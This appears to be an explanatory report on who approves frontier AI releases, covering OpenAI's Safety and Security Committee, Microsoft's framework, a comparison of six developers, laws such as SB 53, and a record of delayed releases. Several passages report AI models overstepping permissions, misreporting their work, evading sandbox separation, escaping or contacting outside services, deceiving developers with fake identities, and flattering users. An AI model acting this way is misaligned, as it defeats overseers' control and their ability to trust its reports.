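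The attorneys general of California and Delaware, who oversee charities in their states, reviewed the restructuring and agreed not to object if OpenAI met certain conditions. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) keeps the SSC within the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation. The SSC can require the for-profit corporation to take steps to reduce a risk, "up to and including halting the release of models", even when a model is within the company's own risk thresholds.

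The corporation also had to sign a contract giving the SSC "an effective approval right" over its actions on safety and security. On those matters, the corporation's directors and the SSC's members may consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' financial interests.

The SSC can, at least on paper, halt a release against the chief executive's wishes. It is less clear whether every release needs the SSC's prior approval. An "effective" approval right could mean that the corporation must wait for the SSC to agree, or only that the SSC can block a release by objecting in time. In the second case, a release could go ahead if the SSC said nothing. The answer should be in the contract, which OpenAI has not published. Not For Private Gain adds that OpenAI has never explained which decisions count as "safety and security". Executives could, for example, describe a shorter testing period as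 a scheduling decision.

Zico Kolter, who chairs the SSC, said that the agreements largely confirmed powers the committee already had, according to Fortune (2025). The memorandum supports this, describing the approval right as "consistent with current practice". The attorneys general mainly made those powers harder to take away. Neither side can end the California agreement alone, and a San Francisco court would hear any dispute over it.

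OpenAI must also give California's attorney general advance notice of any material change to the SSC's authority, but it does not explicitly need the attorney general's consent. Even so, notice alone does not seem to be enough for OpenAI to weaken the committee. OpenAI promised that the SSC "will continue to have" the power to halt releases, and the attorney general could argue that a duty to give notice does not cancel that promise. OpenAI might argue that notice is enough, but that reading would let it undo one of the main conditions by sending a letter.

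Robert Bartlett, a professor at Stanford Law School, said the deal envisions a "pretty active role" for the SSC, according to Route Fifty's *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025). The SSC's record is consistent with that. Kolter testified in Musk v. Altman that he recalled two formal requests to hold back a model and that nobody had resisted, according to Not For Private Gain.

The SSC needs staff and information to play an active role. Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the nonprofit employs anyone to help the SSC, whose members are part-time directors. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified that the corporation "ensures safety" and called the nonprofit a "grantmaking organization". He had been asked whether the nonprofit had safety researchers, so he was not necessarily denying its oversight role. Still, the SSC seems to depend heavily on information from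 the company it supervises.

The Hugging Face break-in showed why this matters. An OpenAI team noticed as early as May 2026 that AI agents in supposedly separate test environments were exchanging messages, but did not understand the significance. On 27 June, staff linked suspicious activity to a cybersecurity test and advised that stopping the test "was not required". OpenAI has said that the SSC will oversee its investigation, but it is not publicly known whether anyone told the committee about the earlier warnings. The directors had a similar problem with the Indian test in 2022.

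### Who sits on the committee

The SSC had four members in November 2025. They included Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, and Paul Nakasone, a retired general who had led US Cyber Command. Adam D'Angelo and Nicole Seligman held the other two seats when OpenAI made the committee independent in 2024. Paul Christiano joined in September 2026, so the committee has five members if nobody has left.

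Christiano knows the subject unusually well for a company director. He worked at OpenAI and later founded the Alignment Research Center, one of the outside groups that tested GPT-4. He then became a senior adviser at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

The OpenAI Foundation announced that Christiano would be a non-voting observer on the OpenAI corporation's board, whereas Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026) reported that he was joining the boards of both OpenAI and its nonprofit. The Foundation's description is more reliable, and the difference affects whether OpenAI has met the attorneys general's conditions.

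Delaware gave OpenAI a year from the restructuring to have at least two nonprofit directors, including the SSC's chair, who were not on the corporation's board, according to Delaware News' *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). Kolter was the only such director until Christiano joined, about seven weeks before the deadline. California asked for one "current" director besides the chair to serve only on the nonprofit board. Read strictly, "current" could mean someone who was already a director in October 2025, which would exclude Christiano. But the purpose was to have a second director without a vote in the corporation, and his appointment achieves that.

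The remaining members of the nonprofit board also sit on the corporation's board. Not For Private Gain points out that David Vélez and Robin Vince, whom OpenAI appointed to both boards in July 2026, run companies that are significant OpenAI customers. Directors have a clear legal duty to put the mission first on safety matters whichever board they are serving on, but it is still awkward for them to consider stopping a product they have just helped the corporation plan.

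### Microsoft's executives decide

Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework*, revised in February 2026, covers models that could help people build weapons or carry out cyberattacks, as well as advanced autonomy, loss of human control and harmful manipulation. Staff test the most advanced models during training, after training and before deployment. They start with general benchmarks for abilities such as reasoning and software engineering. If a model does well enough on these, they examine it for dangerous abilities and rate its risk as low, medium, high or critical.

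A model rated high or critical needs more safeguards until its risk falls to medium or low. Microsoft promises to pause development and deployment if it finds a risk that it cannot reduce enough. However, it has not yet set thresholds for loss of control or manipulation, so it is unclear what result in those areas would delay a release.

Staff then send a recommendation to the Executive Officers in charge of AI governance. Staff must argue that safeguards have reduced the risk enough, that the benefits outweigh the risk that remains, and that Microsoft can deploy the model securely. The Executive Officers or their delegates make the final decision. They are also responsible for checking that staff made the recommendation in good faith.

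This is a useful check on staff who play down a model's risks, but it does not constrain the executives. Microsoft mentions internal audit and oversight by its board of directors, but it does not describe anyone outside management who must approve a release, or a body like OpenAI's SSC that can halt one.

Microsoft also hasn't made clear whether a small live test needs the executives' approval. Its list of possible safeguards includes a phased release, in which selected users try a model before it becomes generally available. The executives decide on "deployment", which the framework does not define. Someone who wanted to run another live test could still argue that it was a way to gather evidence for the executives' decision and did not need their approval.

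OpenAI's models mostly fall outside this process. Microsoft says its framework governs "first party" development, meaning the models it builds itself. The framework also covers another company's model if Microsoft fine-tunes it with more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. If Microsoft doesn't know the original figure, the threshold is a third of 10^25 operations. For GPT-4, it would be nearly 7 × 10^24 operations, based on Epoch AI's estimate of the computing power used to train the model. Connecting GPT-4 to Bing's search index, as Microsoft did in 2022, would not have counted as fine-tuning.

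The first round of tests in Microsoft's framework probably applies only to Microsoft's own models. Microsoft says it runs these tests on "any model" subject to frontier rules in laws such as the EU AI Act, which taken literally would include OpenAI's newest models. But if Microsoft meant every company's models, it would hardly need a separate rule for those it fine-tunes.

OpenAI's models still go through Microsoft's general AI governance programme, which covers everything Microsoft deploys. This programme appears to continue the product review that used to follow the DSB's review. The framework does not specify what happens if Microsoft's reviewers consider a model too dangerous after OpenAI has approved it. Microsoft could presumably decline to sell it.

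### What became of the Deployment Safety Board

Neither company appears to have announced that the DSB has closed, and a Microsoft spokesman still referred to it in June 2024. Since then, OpenAI's rules on decisions have named the SAG, company leaders and the directors, while Microsoft's rules have named its Executive Officers. California's agreement with OpenAI deals only with the SSC. If a joint board still had to approve releases, it would be strange for both companies to leave it out of documents meant to explain who approves them.

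The DSB's work most likely passed to separate groups in each company. A spokesperson told Obsolete in 2025 that OpenAI had consolidated "all governance under the Safety Advisory Group". If "all" included OpenAI's share of the DSB's work, the joint board may have lost its role when OpenAI made this change. Alternatively, the DSB may still exist under a private agreement, perhaps as a place to exchange test results.

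The published terms of the partnership include little about safety. In October 2025, the companies announced a new agreement that extended Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's models and products until 2032. Those rights include models developed after OpenAI reaches artificial general intelligence (AGI), "with appropriate safety guardrails". The companies did not explain in the announcement what the guardrails were or who would judge whether they were appropriate. Under the agreement, an independent panel would verify any claim that OpenAI had reached AGI, but the panel's finding affects commercial rights and is not a safety review.

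Suppose Microsoft wanted to test another unreleased OpenAI model on a small share of Bing users. OpenAI would probably treat supplying the model for this test as a new deployment, and the SAG would settle any doubt about whether it needed a review. The SSC could order OpenAI to withhold the model, but it oversees only the nonprofit and the companies the nonprofit controls, which do not include Microsoft. If Microsoft already had the model, as it did in 2022, no published rule would require anyone from OpenAI to approve the test. The joint rule that the companies described in 2023 would probably have required the DSB's approval.

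### Six developers compared

Four other large developers have published similar policies: Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, Meta's Frontier AI Framework and Amazon's Frontier Model Safety Framework. The table uses the versions of these four that were in force in 2025. Developers revise such policies often, and Anthropic has since issued a new one, so some details may have changed.

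| Developer | Who reviews | Who decides | Who can overrule | Partner pilots covered? | Internal deployment covered? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | SAG | Chief executive or delegate | SSC can halt a release; the board can reverse a decision | Not mentioned; SAG settles unclear cases | Yes, for significant new agents and Critical models |
| Microsoft | Staff who assess the model | Executive Officers or delegates | No specific body named | Not mentioned; outside models enter mainly if heavily fine-tuned | Partly; tests start during training |
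| Anthropic | Safety staff and the Responsible Scaling Officer | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | No specific veto; directors and a separate trust are informed first | Partly; safeguards must also work in a partner's systems | Yes, including use by employees |
| Google DeepMind | Internal safety councils | The responsible council | No specific body named | Unclear; some approvals are tied to general availability | Yes, for large-scale use and certain risks |
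| Meta | Product or research teams and specialist reviewers | A leadership team | No specific body named | Not mentioned | Partly; few staff may use high-risk models |
| Amazon | Evaluation team | Senior leaders | No specific body named | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |

OpenAI has the clearest veto held by people outside management, though its safety staff can only advise. Google DeepMind's system is closest to the DSB's, because its councils approve releases rather than just recommend them. But the councils are internal, and Google's management could presumably change their members.

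Anthropic has an unusual trust, whose trustees hold no shares in the company and can choose a majority of its directors. The trustees have no stated power to block a particular model, but executives who ignored serious objections might eventually face a less friendly board. At the other companies, too, directors can normally overrule the chief executive even if the safety policy doesn't mention it, as long as they hear of the release in time.

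The largest remaining gap is that none of the six developers clearly requires a partner to get approval before trying an unreleased model on the partner's own customers. Anthropic's rule addresses partners most directly, but it concerns whether safeguards work in another company's systems.

### What makes the rules binding

The DSB's rule was a private arrangement in 2022, but since January 2026 California's SB 53 has required large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. The law also forbids materially false statements about whether a developer has complied.

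SB 53 does not require a review board or specify who must approve a release. It requires a developer to describe how it governs these decisions and to follow that description. Microsoft could face a penalty if it deployed one of its own frontier models without a decision from its Executive Officers, but the officers could probably approve a model against their experts' advice and still comply with Microsoft's framework.

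OpenAI has two frameworks, the Preparedness Framework and the narrower *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it uses to comply with the law and which has the same title as Microsoft's. In the narrower framework, OpenAI promises not to deploy a model while the remaining risk is above an acceptable level. This framework covers internal use only "in some cases", where a model might get around human oversight. For details of who decides, OpenAI refers readers to an appendix of the Preparedness Framework.

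California could argue that this reference makes the appendix part of OpenAI's legal commitments. OpenAI could answer that it was only directing readers to more information. Even if the state won, it might gain little, because the appendix lets leaders decide without the SAG. The SSC's power to halt a release has a firmer legal basis in the agreement with the attorney general.

Not For Private Gain regards the narrower legal framework as a retreat. For example, the Preparedness Framework commits OpenAI to work with outside evaluators if suitable ones are available and OpenAI decides that a model warrants deeper testing. In the legal document, OpenAI says only that it "may solicit and obtain input" from experts. OpenAI responds that the legal document sets a baseline and the Preparedness Framework can go further. That is reasonable, but OpenAI can be fined for breaking only the legal document,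 so it has an incentive to put its more ambitious promises in the Preparedness Framework.

New York's RAISE Act will impose similar duties from 2027, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Developers will have to report serious safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. Like SB 53, the act does not require state approval before a release.

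The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks. Developers can show that they are doing so by following the EU's voluntary code of practice, which OpenAI, Microsoft, Anthropic, Google and Amazon signed. Meta refused to sign, but must still obey the Act. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

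The code asks companies to assign responsibility for managing and overseeing these risks. OpenAI has given the oversight role in Europe to the directors of its Irish subsidiary. OpenAI's framework does not specify whether the directors could block a European release that the chief executive had approved.

Complying with these rules may not make a model safe enough. METR (2025), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published a safety framework template based mainly on the EU code and partly on SB 53, but said it did not believe the template "reduces risks to acceptable levels". METR wrote it to show what regulators ask for, and its own recommendations would be stricter.

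OpenAI has changed its position on how strict the rules should be. In August 2025, OpenAI (2025) urged California to align its requirements with the EU code and federal testing, and it lobbied against SB 53. A year later it called for the law to go further. Fortune (2026) quoted an expert who thought this could help prevent a disaster but might also protect OpenAI's lead by hindering competitors.

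### What outsiders can see

Developers publish system cards and summaries of their risk assessments, but seldom the advice that their leaders received. OpenAI's employees can ask for a summary of the SAG's recommendation on a model, so they could discover that leaders had released it against the group's advice. SB 53 protects certain safety staff who report a catastrophic danger or a violation of the law.

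OpenAI must also publish a yearly report on progress towards its mission. The first was due around the end of October 2026. Not For Private Gain asked the company to explain in the report when the SSC had delayed releases and what staff and money the committee had. The agreement with California does not require that much detail.

Some outside evaluators now work inside the companies. In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that six METR employees would have access similar to its own staff's. Anthropic compared them to the examiners regulators place inside banks. It cannot veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions.

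OpenAI reached agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire the following month. According to its announcement, *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, each group works within an agreed scope and publishes independently. OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask the group to delay publication.

The comparison with bank examiners is helpful but somewhat overstates METR's power. A bank examiner works for an authority that can order the bank to change what it is doing, whereas METR can only report what it finds. Even so, an embedded evaluator might notice a missed review when it happens. The public learned of the missed review in India about a year and a half later.

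Governments also test models. In 2025 OpenAI formally committed to working with CAISI on evaluations of abilities that matter for national security, and Britain's AI Security Institute tests models from leading developers. This testing is voluntary in both countries, and a bad result does not by itself oblige a company to delay a release. Governments can still apply pressure in other ways. Altman said US officials decided which customers got access during the preview of GPT-5.6, a power that none of these testing agreements gives them.

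## What the record of releases shows

OpenAI and Anthropic have both held back models on safety grounds, but public accounts rarely say that a review board made the decision. The main exception is testimony from Zico Kolter, chair of OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, about two formal requests to hold back a model at the company. Kolter said nobody resisted, so the requests do not show whether the committee could stop a release that executives wanted.

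| Case | What happened | Who decided | Review body's known role |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, May 2024 | OpenAI released it after about a week of safety testing | OpenAI | The Safety Advisory Group (SAG) rated the risk |
| GPT-4.1, April 2025 | OpenAI released it without a system card | OpenAI | Not reported |
| GPT-4o update, April 2025 | OpenAI released it despite some testers' doubts, then withdrew it | OpenAI | Not reported |
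| OpenAI's open-weight model, summer 2025 | OpenAI delayed it twice and released it in August | Altman announced the delays | SAG reviewed the final tests |
| Unnamed OpenAI model or models, before May 2026 | OpenAI held back after formal requests | SSC, apparently without resistance | SSC apparently made the requests |
| ChatGPT's "adult mode", March 2026 | OpenAI shelved it indefinitely | OpenAI | Advisers warned against it |
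| Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | Anthropic gave access only to selected organisations | Anthropic | Not reported |
| GPT-5.6, June 2026 | OpenAI staggered the release | OpenAI, at the US government's request | Not reported |
| GPT-6 Astra, August and September 2026 | OpenAI slowed its work, then released the model with limits | OpenAI | Not reported |
| GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026 | OpenAI cancelled the October release | OpenAI | Not reported |

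### GPT-6.1 Astra

GPT-6.1 Astra was due to succeed GPT-6 Astra in ChatGPT and in Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. On 28 September 2026, the day before OpenAI's annual developer conference, the Wall Street Journal reported that the company had dropped the release, and OpenAI confirmed it. According to Stanciuc (2026), *OpenAI cancels October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after failed safety tests*, OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said the model had become less lazy but "didn't quite meet the bar" in two respects. It did not reliably stay within its task and permissions, and it did not always tell users accurately what it had done. Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, adds that it tended to go beyond a request without asking for further directions.

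Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, doubts that OpenAI's announcement was a publicity stunt, because some users responded to the decision by promising to switch to Anthropic's models, and investors had already been reacting badly to talk of safety problems.

In the statements reporters quoted, Jain explained the test results but did not say whether the SAG, the SSC or executives had made the decision. The Associated Press report *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) attributes the decision to concerns raised by OpenAI's researchers. When Jackson calls it "seemingly unilateral", he means that OpenAI acted without a government, not that executives acted without their own committees.

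An executive most likely made the final decision, because OpenAI's rules assign such decisions to the chief executive or a delegate. The SAG may have recommended it. The SSC may also have asked for it, and its earlier requests make that more plausible. If the SSC had overruled executives, OpenAI would have had some reason to publicise it, since critics were asking for proof that the directors were active. But companies seldom publish what their directors discuss, so the lack of any mention of the SSC is only weak evidence that it wasn't involved.

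The kind of test that the model failed also makes the SAG's role uncertain. The SAG oversees the Preparedness Framework, and misreporting its work does not by itself put a model over any of the framework's thresholds, although dishonesty matters a great deal in a model that is also a skilled hacker. The SAG could have considered the results when it judged whether the safeguards were good enough. Or the model could have failed a standard test that the safety staff run before any launch, in which case the committee may have had nothing to debate. OpenAI had such a test at an earlier stage for the previous model. Its safety overview for GPT-6 Astra describes a "blocking alignment evaluation process before internal use", which a model presumably had to pass before employees could work with it.

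News reports disagree about whether OpenAI cancelled the model or delayed it. Beaumont writes of a delay, while Ray and Stanciuc write that OpenAI would not release the model. Both descriptions are partly right. According to Jackson, OpenAI said it would keep using the same base model for later versions of GPT-6 while it worked on the faults. So OpenAI gave up one version and its launch date but kept the base model, in which it had invested heavily. A board that wanted to stop the base model altogether would probably meet more resistance.

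OpenAI's release standards also did not keep every troubling model from the public. On the day of the announcement, Britain's AI Security Institute reported that GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI had released on 3 September, carried out unsanctioned attacks in simulations more often than the company's earlier models. Jackson quotes examples from the report, such as creating fake identities to deceive software developers. The model often appeared to detect that it was in a simulation, so it might behave better elsewhere, but it also attacked targets that it described as real. OpenAI's tests may have missed this behaviour, or OpenAI may have seen similar behaviour and accepted the risk.

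Jackson thinks OpenAI made the right decision but should not have been the one to make it, because a company has a financial incentive to offer the best model on the market and its rivals may be less careful. An internal board with a veto would answer only part of this objection, because it could restrain OpenAI's executives but not its competitors.

### The slowdown before GPT-6 Astra

A month earlier, a written rule had a clearer effect. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI said it "cannot rule out" that GPT-6 Astra, still in development, had reached the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the company expanded its safety tests and paused internal work that did not meet stricter security requirements. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) suggested this might be the first public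 example of a leading developer slowing a model specifically because of its hacking ability.

OpenAI's framework already required something like this. In 2025, OpenAI promised to have sufficient safeguards for a model that reaches a Critical threshold "during development, irrespective of deployment plans". The tests were uncertain enough that the company could have denied the model was near the threshold, but it chose the more cautious reading. The SAG would normally have been involved in that judgment, but the published accounts describe the slowdown as the company's decision.

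The Hugging Face break-in in July had given OpenAI a second reason to slow down. Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, links the pause in training to the escape of an unreleased model and says OpenAI also moved resources to safety work. As part of the pause, OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks on the newest model it planned to release, according to a Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026).

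OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra less than four weeks after it announced the slowdown. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that the company's president, Greg Brockman, called it a "generational leap". Two days earlier, Fortune (2026) had reported that OpenAI would limit the release because of concerns about hacking. The delay was short, and OpenAI still began selling a model at its own highest level of cyber risk. How much the pause achieved depends on how far the new safeguards reduced that risk.

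Another pause that autumn followed an incident on 20 September, when an AI agent in training used a misconfigured part of the network to send questions to an outside chatbot. Monitoring software detected this within 15 minutes, a person began investigating three minutes later, and staff stopped the task after two and a half hours. 日本時事新聞 reports that OpenAI then halted training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October. The company dropped GPT-6.1 Astra during this halt. Its executives had already accepted that development would slow, so they may have found it easier to give up a launch than in a normal month.

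In November, OpenAI said that its stricter requirements were slowing releases, but it did not list the models affected or the time lost, so outsiders cannot check how large the effect is. The GPT-6.1 decision does make the general claim believable. According to 日本時事新聞's summary of the company's document, a model must now pass a safety review before it moves from research to internal use and again before it goes to the public. If the evidence falls short, OpenAI may stop training or give up the release. The SSC oversees the decisions at each stage, and the SAG "may" check them, which leaves open how often it does.

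### Restricted and delayed releases

When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, it said it did not plan to make the model generally available because it was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic gave access to about 50 companies and organisations that build or maintain important software, so that they could find and repair flaws before attackers had similar tools.

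Anthropic also wrote in the model's system card that its Responsible Scaling Policy had not required the restriction. The company's leaders therefore went further than their own rules required, and they did not present the decision as a review body's. This shows that executives sometimes restrain themselves, but not whether anyone could have stopped them if they had preferred a general release.

The restriction may have had commercial advantages too. Mythos Preview was expensive to run, and some observers suspected that Anthropic lacked the computing power to offer it to everyone. Both explanations could be true, since a company that cannot serve millions of customers loses less by restricting access.

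*The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release* (Stan, 2026) reports that in June 2026 the Trump administration asked OpenAI to stagger the release of GPT-5.6 because of security concerns. This is the only case in the table where an outside body is publicly known to have limited a release. OpenAI may have had little real choice, but officials made a request, and a company can comply with a request without accepting that anyone has a veto.

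The SAG's work between a delay and a release is best documented for OpenAI's 2025 open-weight model. Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it on their own computers, so the developer cannot withdraw it later or stop people from removing its safety training. Altman first postponed the model in June 2025, saying that the research team had done something unexpected that would be worth the wait. In July he postponed it again to run more safety tests and review high-risk areas. Particle.news' *OpenAI Indefinitely Delays Open-Weight Model Launch* notes that this was the second delay in four weeks and that OpenAI did not set a new date.

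OpenAI used some of the extra time to train the model further, as an attacker might, to make it as capable as possible in biology and hacking, and then tested it. According to the model card, the SAG reviewed these tests and concluded that even the modified version did not reach the High threshold in either area. OpenAI released the model as gpt-oss on 5 August, 25 days after Altman's second announcement.

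The SAG's conclusion mattered because most safeguards stop working once outsiders have the weights. If the model had reached the High threshold, it would have been very hard for OpenAI to release it without breaking its own framework. But the SAG approved the model, and Altman had announced the delay before the SAG reached its conclusion. The Chinese company Moonshot introduced its own open model, Kimi K2, in the same week as the second delay. This gave OpenAI a reason to hurry, but also a reason to spend longer improving a model that people would immediately compare with Kimi.

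### Kokotajlo's judgment of the Deployment Safety Board

On the other side, Daniel Kokotajlo, the former OpenAI researcher who disclosed the Indian test, believed that OpenAI's safety protocols "rarely seemed to slow anything down", Kevin Roose reported in the New York Times in June 2024. The wording is Roose's, and it refers to the company's protocols in general, with the Deployment Safety Board (DSB) as the main example. OpenAI replied that it was proud of its record of providing capable and safe systems and believed in its scientific approach to risk, but it gave no example of a release that the DSB had delayed.

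Kokotajlo worked at OpenAI from 2022 until April 2024, so he was there for the DSB's first reviews. He had a good view of the company's general pace, but no one has said he was a member of the DSB, and he might not have heard about objections its members settled privately. "Rarely" also allows for exceptions, possibly including the GPT-4 features that Helen Toner found had not been approved.

OpenAI waited seven months after training GPT-4 before releasing it, which seems to contradict him. Altman often cited the wait as a sign of care, but OpenAI needed much of that time to make the model usable as well as safe, and nobody has attributed any of the wait to the DSB.

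OpenAI had also delayed a release before it had any such board. In February 2019 it announced GPT-2, a text generator very weak by present standards, but withheld the full version for nine months because it feared that people would use it to produce misleading text. Many researchers thought the fear exaggerated. Since the company's leaders could hold back a model they thought dangerous without a board, a delay after 2021 does not by itself show that the DSB was working.

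### GPT-4o and the fixed launch date

GPT-4o was an early test of the rules OpenAI adopted in December 2023. In July 2024 the Washington Post reported that the company had compressed the safety tests into about a week to meet a May launch date. Employees had received invitations to a launch party before the tests were finished. One person told the newspaper, "We basically failed at the process."

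OpenAI denied cutting corners but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its teams. A member of the testing team said the work was sufficient but that the company was reconsidering its approach. OpenAI also pointed out that it had held back some of the model's audio and video features for more safety work.

A week may be enough, because many tests run automatically and a team that has prepared them can finish faster than one that has to invent them. Setting the launch date before the tests are finished is a more serious problem. Once the company has fixed the date and sent out invitations, a reviewer who finds a problem on the sixth day has to argue for an expensive postponement, and a reviewer who only wants more time will find that argument even harder to win.

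OpenAI published the model's system card in August, almost three months after the launch. According to the card, the SAG recommended a rating of borderline medium risk for persuasion and low risk in the other categories. OpenAI's rules at the time allowed it to release medium-risk models, so the rating gave the company no reason to stop. The case is evidence that the reviewers worked under severe time pressure, but not that leaders overruled them.

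Such complaints continued after 2024. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that some testers had only days to examine OpenAI's newest models, while red teamers had spent months on GPT-4. Johannes Heidecke, then OpenAI's head of safety systems, answered that the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness, partly by automating more of the work. Automation can speed up tests of abilities that OpenAI knows how to measure, but it is less useful for finding unexpected behavior, which people often notice only after using a model for weeks.

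### GPT-4.1 and the missing system card

OpenAI released GPT-4.1 to software developers on 14 April 2025 without the system card it usually publishes with a major model. A spokesman told TechCrunch that GPT-4.1 was "not a frontier model" and so would not get one. When OpenAI added the model to ChatGPT in May, Heidecke said that it did not introduce new ways of interacting with a model and was not more intelligent than o3, which OpenAI had already documented. That month, the company also published some of GPT-4.1's test results on a new web page.

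This reply is reasonable, and it is consistent with what Altman told senators in 2023 about which models went to a safety board, but a less capable model can still have new faults. Soon after the release, the AI researcher Owain Evans reported that when his group trained GPT-4.1 on examples of insecure code, it gave malicious answers to unrelated questions more often than GPT-4o had after similar training.

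OpenAI may have tested GPT-4.1 thoroughly and chosen not to write up the results, so the missing system card doesn't prove that there was no review. But labeling the model as not a frontier model removed the public's main way of checking, so it matters a great deal who decides on that label. Google used a different label to similar effect when it released Gemini 2.5 Pro as an "experimental" model in March 2025. It published a model card only several weeks later, explaining that an experimental release was a way of gathering feedback before general availability.

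A clearer failure followed within days, when OpenAI updated GPT-4o in ChatGPT on 25 April 2025 and the model began to flatter users and agree with almost anything they wrote. Some of OpenAI's expert testers had felt before the launch that the model's behaviour was slightly off. The company went ahead because its automated tests looked good and the users who tried the update in a live test seemed to like it. It began to withdraw the update three days after the launch and admitted that releasing it had been the wrong decision.

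OpenAI then promised to treat problems such as deception and unreliability as reasons to block a launch, even when the evidence was a tester's impression and user data looked favourable. GPT-6.1 Astra had much the same kind of fault, and in 2026 OpenAI stopped it before release. The two decisions suggest that OpenAI now gives these problems more weight than it did in early 2025, but this is only one comparison, and the break-ins in the summer of 2026 had changed much else at the company.

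### What a lack of refusals can prove

A short record with no refusals is not enough to conclude that a board will never refuse a model. Suppose a board refuses a fixed share *p* of the models it reviews, and that each review is independent. The chance that it approves ten models in a row is then (1 − *p*)^10.

If a board refuses one model in ten on average, the chance that it approves ten in a row is 0.9^10, or about 35%. If it refuses 26%, the chance is 0.74^10, or about 5%. Statisticians commonly reject an assumption when the result would have less than a 5% chance of occurring under it. So at 95% confidence, ten reviews without a refusal are compatible with a true refusal rate of up to about 26%, which would be strict.

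The DSB's known record is probably shorter than that. If the "several" models Microsoft mentioned in 2023 were five, and the board approved all of them, the same calculation gives an upper limit of about 45%. Lowering the limit to 5% would take 59 reviews without a refusal, and no developer has released that many frontier models.

The limit is even less certain because real reviews are not independent. The same people often review successive models from the same engineers, under the same chief executive. Board members who are reluctant to refuse one model will probably be reluctant to refuse the next, so ten reviews may provide little more information than two or three. The calculation also assumes that the public would know about a refusal, but nobody outside the companies has a full list of the DSB's decisions. It is also unknown how many reviews led to Kolter's two requests, which would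 suggest an assertive committee if there were five reviews but a rather passive one if there were fifty.

Even a complete record of releases could understate a board's influence. Engineers who know that reviewers will look for a certain fault may repair it first, or withdraw a model that they expect to fail. A board that everyone takes seriously might then have no reason to refuse anything, and its record would match that of a board that approves whatever it receives. To distinguish them, an outsider would need to see earlier drafts of the files, the conditions that reviewers attached to their approvals, and what happened when reviewers asked for more time.

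A halted release can make safety reviewers look more powerful than they are, because executives often have several reasons to stop a product. In March 2026 OpenAI indefinitely postponed a feature that would have allowed erotic conversations in ChatGPT. *OpenAI shelves ChatGPT adult mode, pivoting away from consumer gambles* (2026) reports that its age checks made too many errors and that advisers had warned that the feature could become a "suicide coach". But OpenAI was also moving away from consumer experiments towards business customers and coding tools, and investors had objected too. The advisers may have persuaded the company or only given it a respectable reason to drop a product it no longer wanted.

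The way these cases became public distorts the record further. OpenAI and Anthropic announced or confirmed most of the delays themselves, and companies have an incentive to attribute delays to caution. Most of the complaints about haste came from journalists and current and former employees, who are more likely to notice a rushed launch than a routine one. Neither group has much reason to describe ordinary cases, in which reviewers ask for a few changes, engineers make them, and the model comes out a week late.

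## Research on review boards, and a board that was overruled

Outsiders cannot count how often a board refuses approval, so researchers have mostly studied which rules would allow it to refuse. *How to design an AI ethics board* (Schuett, Reuel and Carlier, 2023) describes the choices a company makes when setting up a board, from its legal form to its budget. Its advice is based on general principles and a handful of existing boards. The advice is plausible but largely untested, because nobody has compared AI companies whose boards have strong powers with companies whose boards do not.

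### Binding decisions, information and dismissal

An external board is a separate legal entity, and its contract with the company can make its decisions binding. An internal board consists of employees, who find things out more easily because they know whom to ask. But management can disband an internal board, and members who object to a product have little protection. Schuett and colleagues thought it very difficult, perhaps impossible, to make an internal board's decisions legally binding. Even an external board can't physically prevent a launch, and the worst legal consequence of ignoring its decision is liability for breach of contract. Schuett and colleagues knew of only one ethics board with binding powers, Meta's Oversight Board, which rules on Facebook and Instagram posts, not new products.

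The Deployment Safety Board (DSB) falls between the two types. Its members presumably worked for OpenAI or Microsoft, but it served both companies, so a contract between them could have required each to follow its decisions. Neither company has published such a term.

A board also needs information that the company has not filtered. Managers can withhold a bad result, send it late or bury it in a long document. The paper therefore advises boards to combine several sources and get to know a few trusted employees. To protect members, it recommends that they be removed only by a special majority and for a serious reason, such as breaking the board's code of conduct, and never for how they decided a case.

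Voting rules can matter as much as formal powers. Schuett and colleagues warn that a board that needs a very large majority may be unable to decide anything. The default then determines whether a release goes ahead. For example, if a joint board had three members from each company and needed four votes to act, either company's members could block a release that required the board's approval, or let through one that went ahead unless the board objected. OpenAI's use of the word "approves" suggests that the DSB had the stricter default, with releases requiring its approval.

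A review board can do harm if other teams rely on it and test less carefully. The risk is greatest when a part-time board can only skim the evidence.

### Who decides that a review is due

None of these powers helps if nobody sends the board a case, as happened in India. One remedy is internal audit. *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (Schuett, 2023) describes the "three lines" model that many large companies use. The first line is the managers who run the business, the second is the risk specialists who advise and challenge them, and the third is the auditors who tell the directors whether the first two are working.

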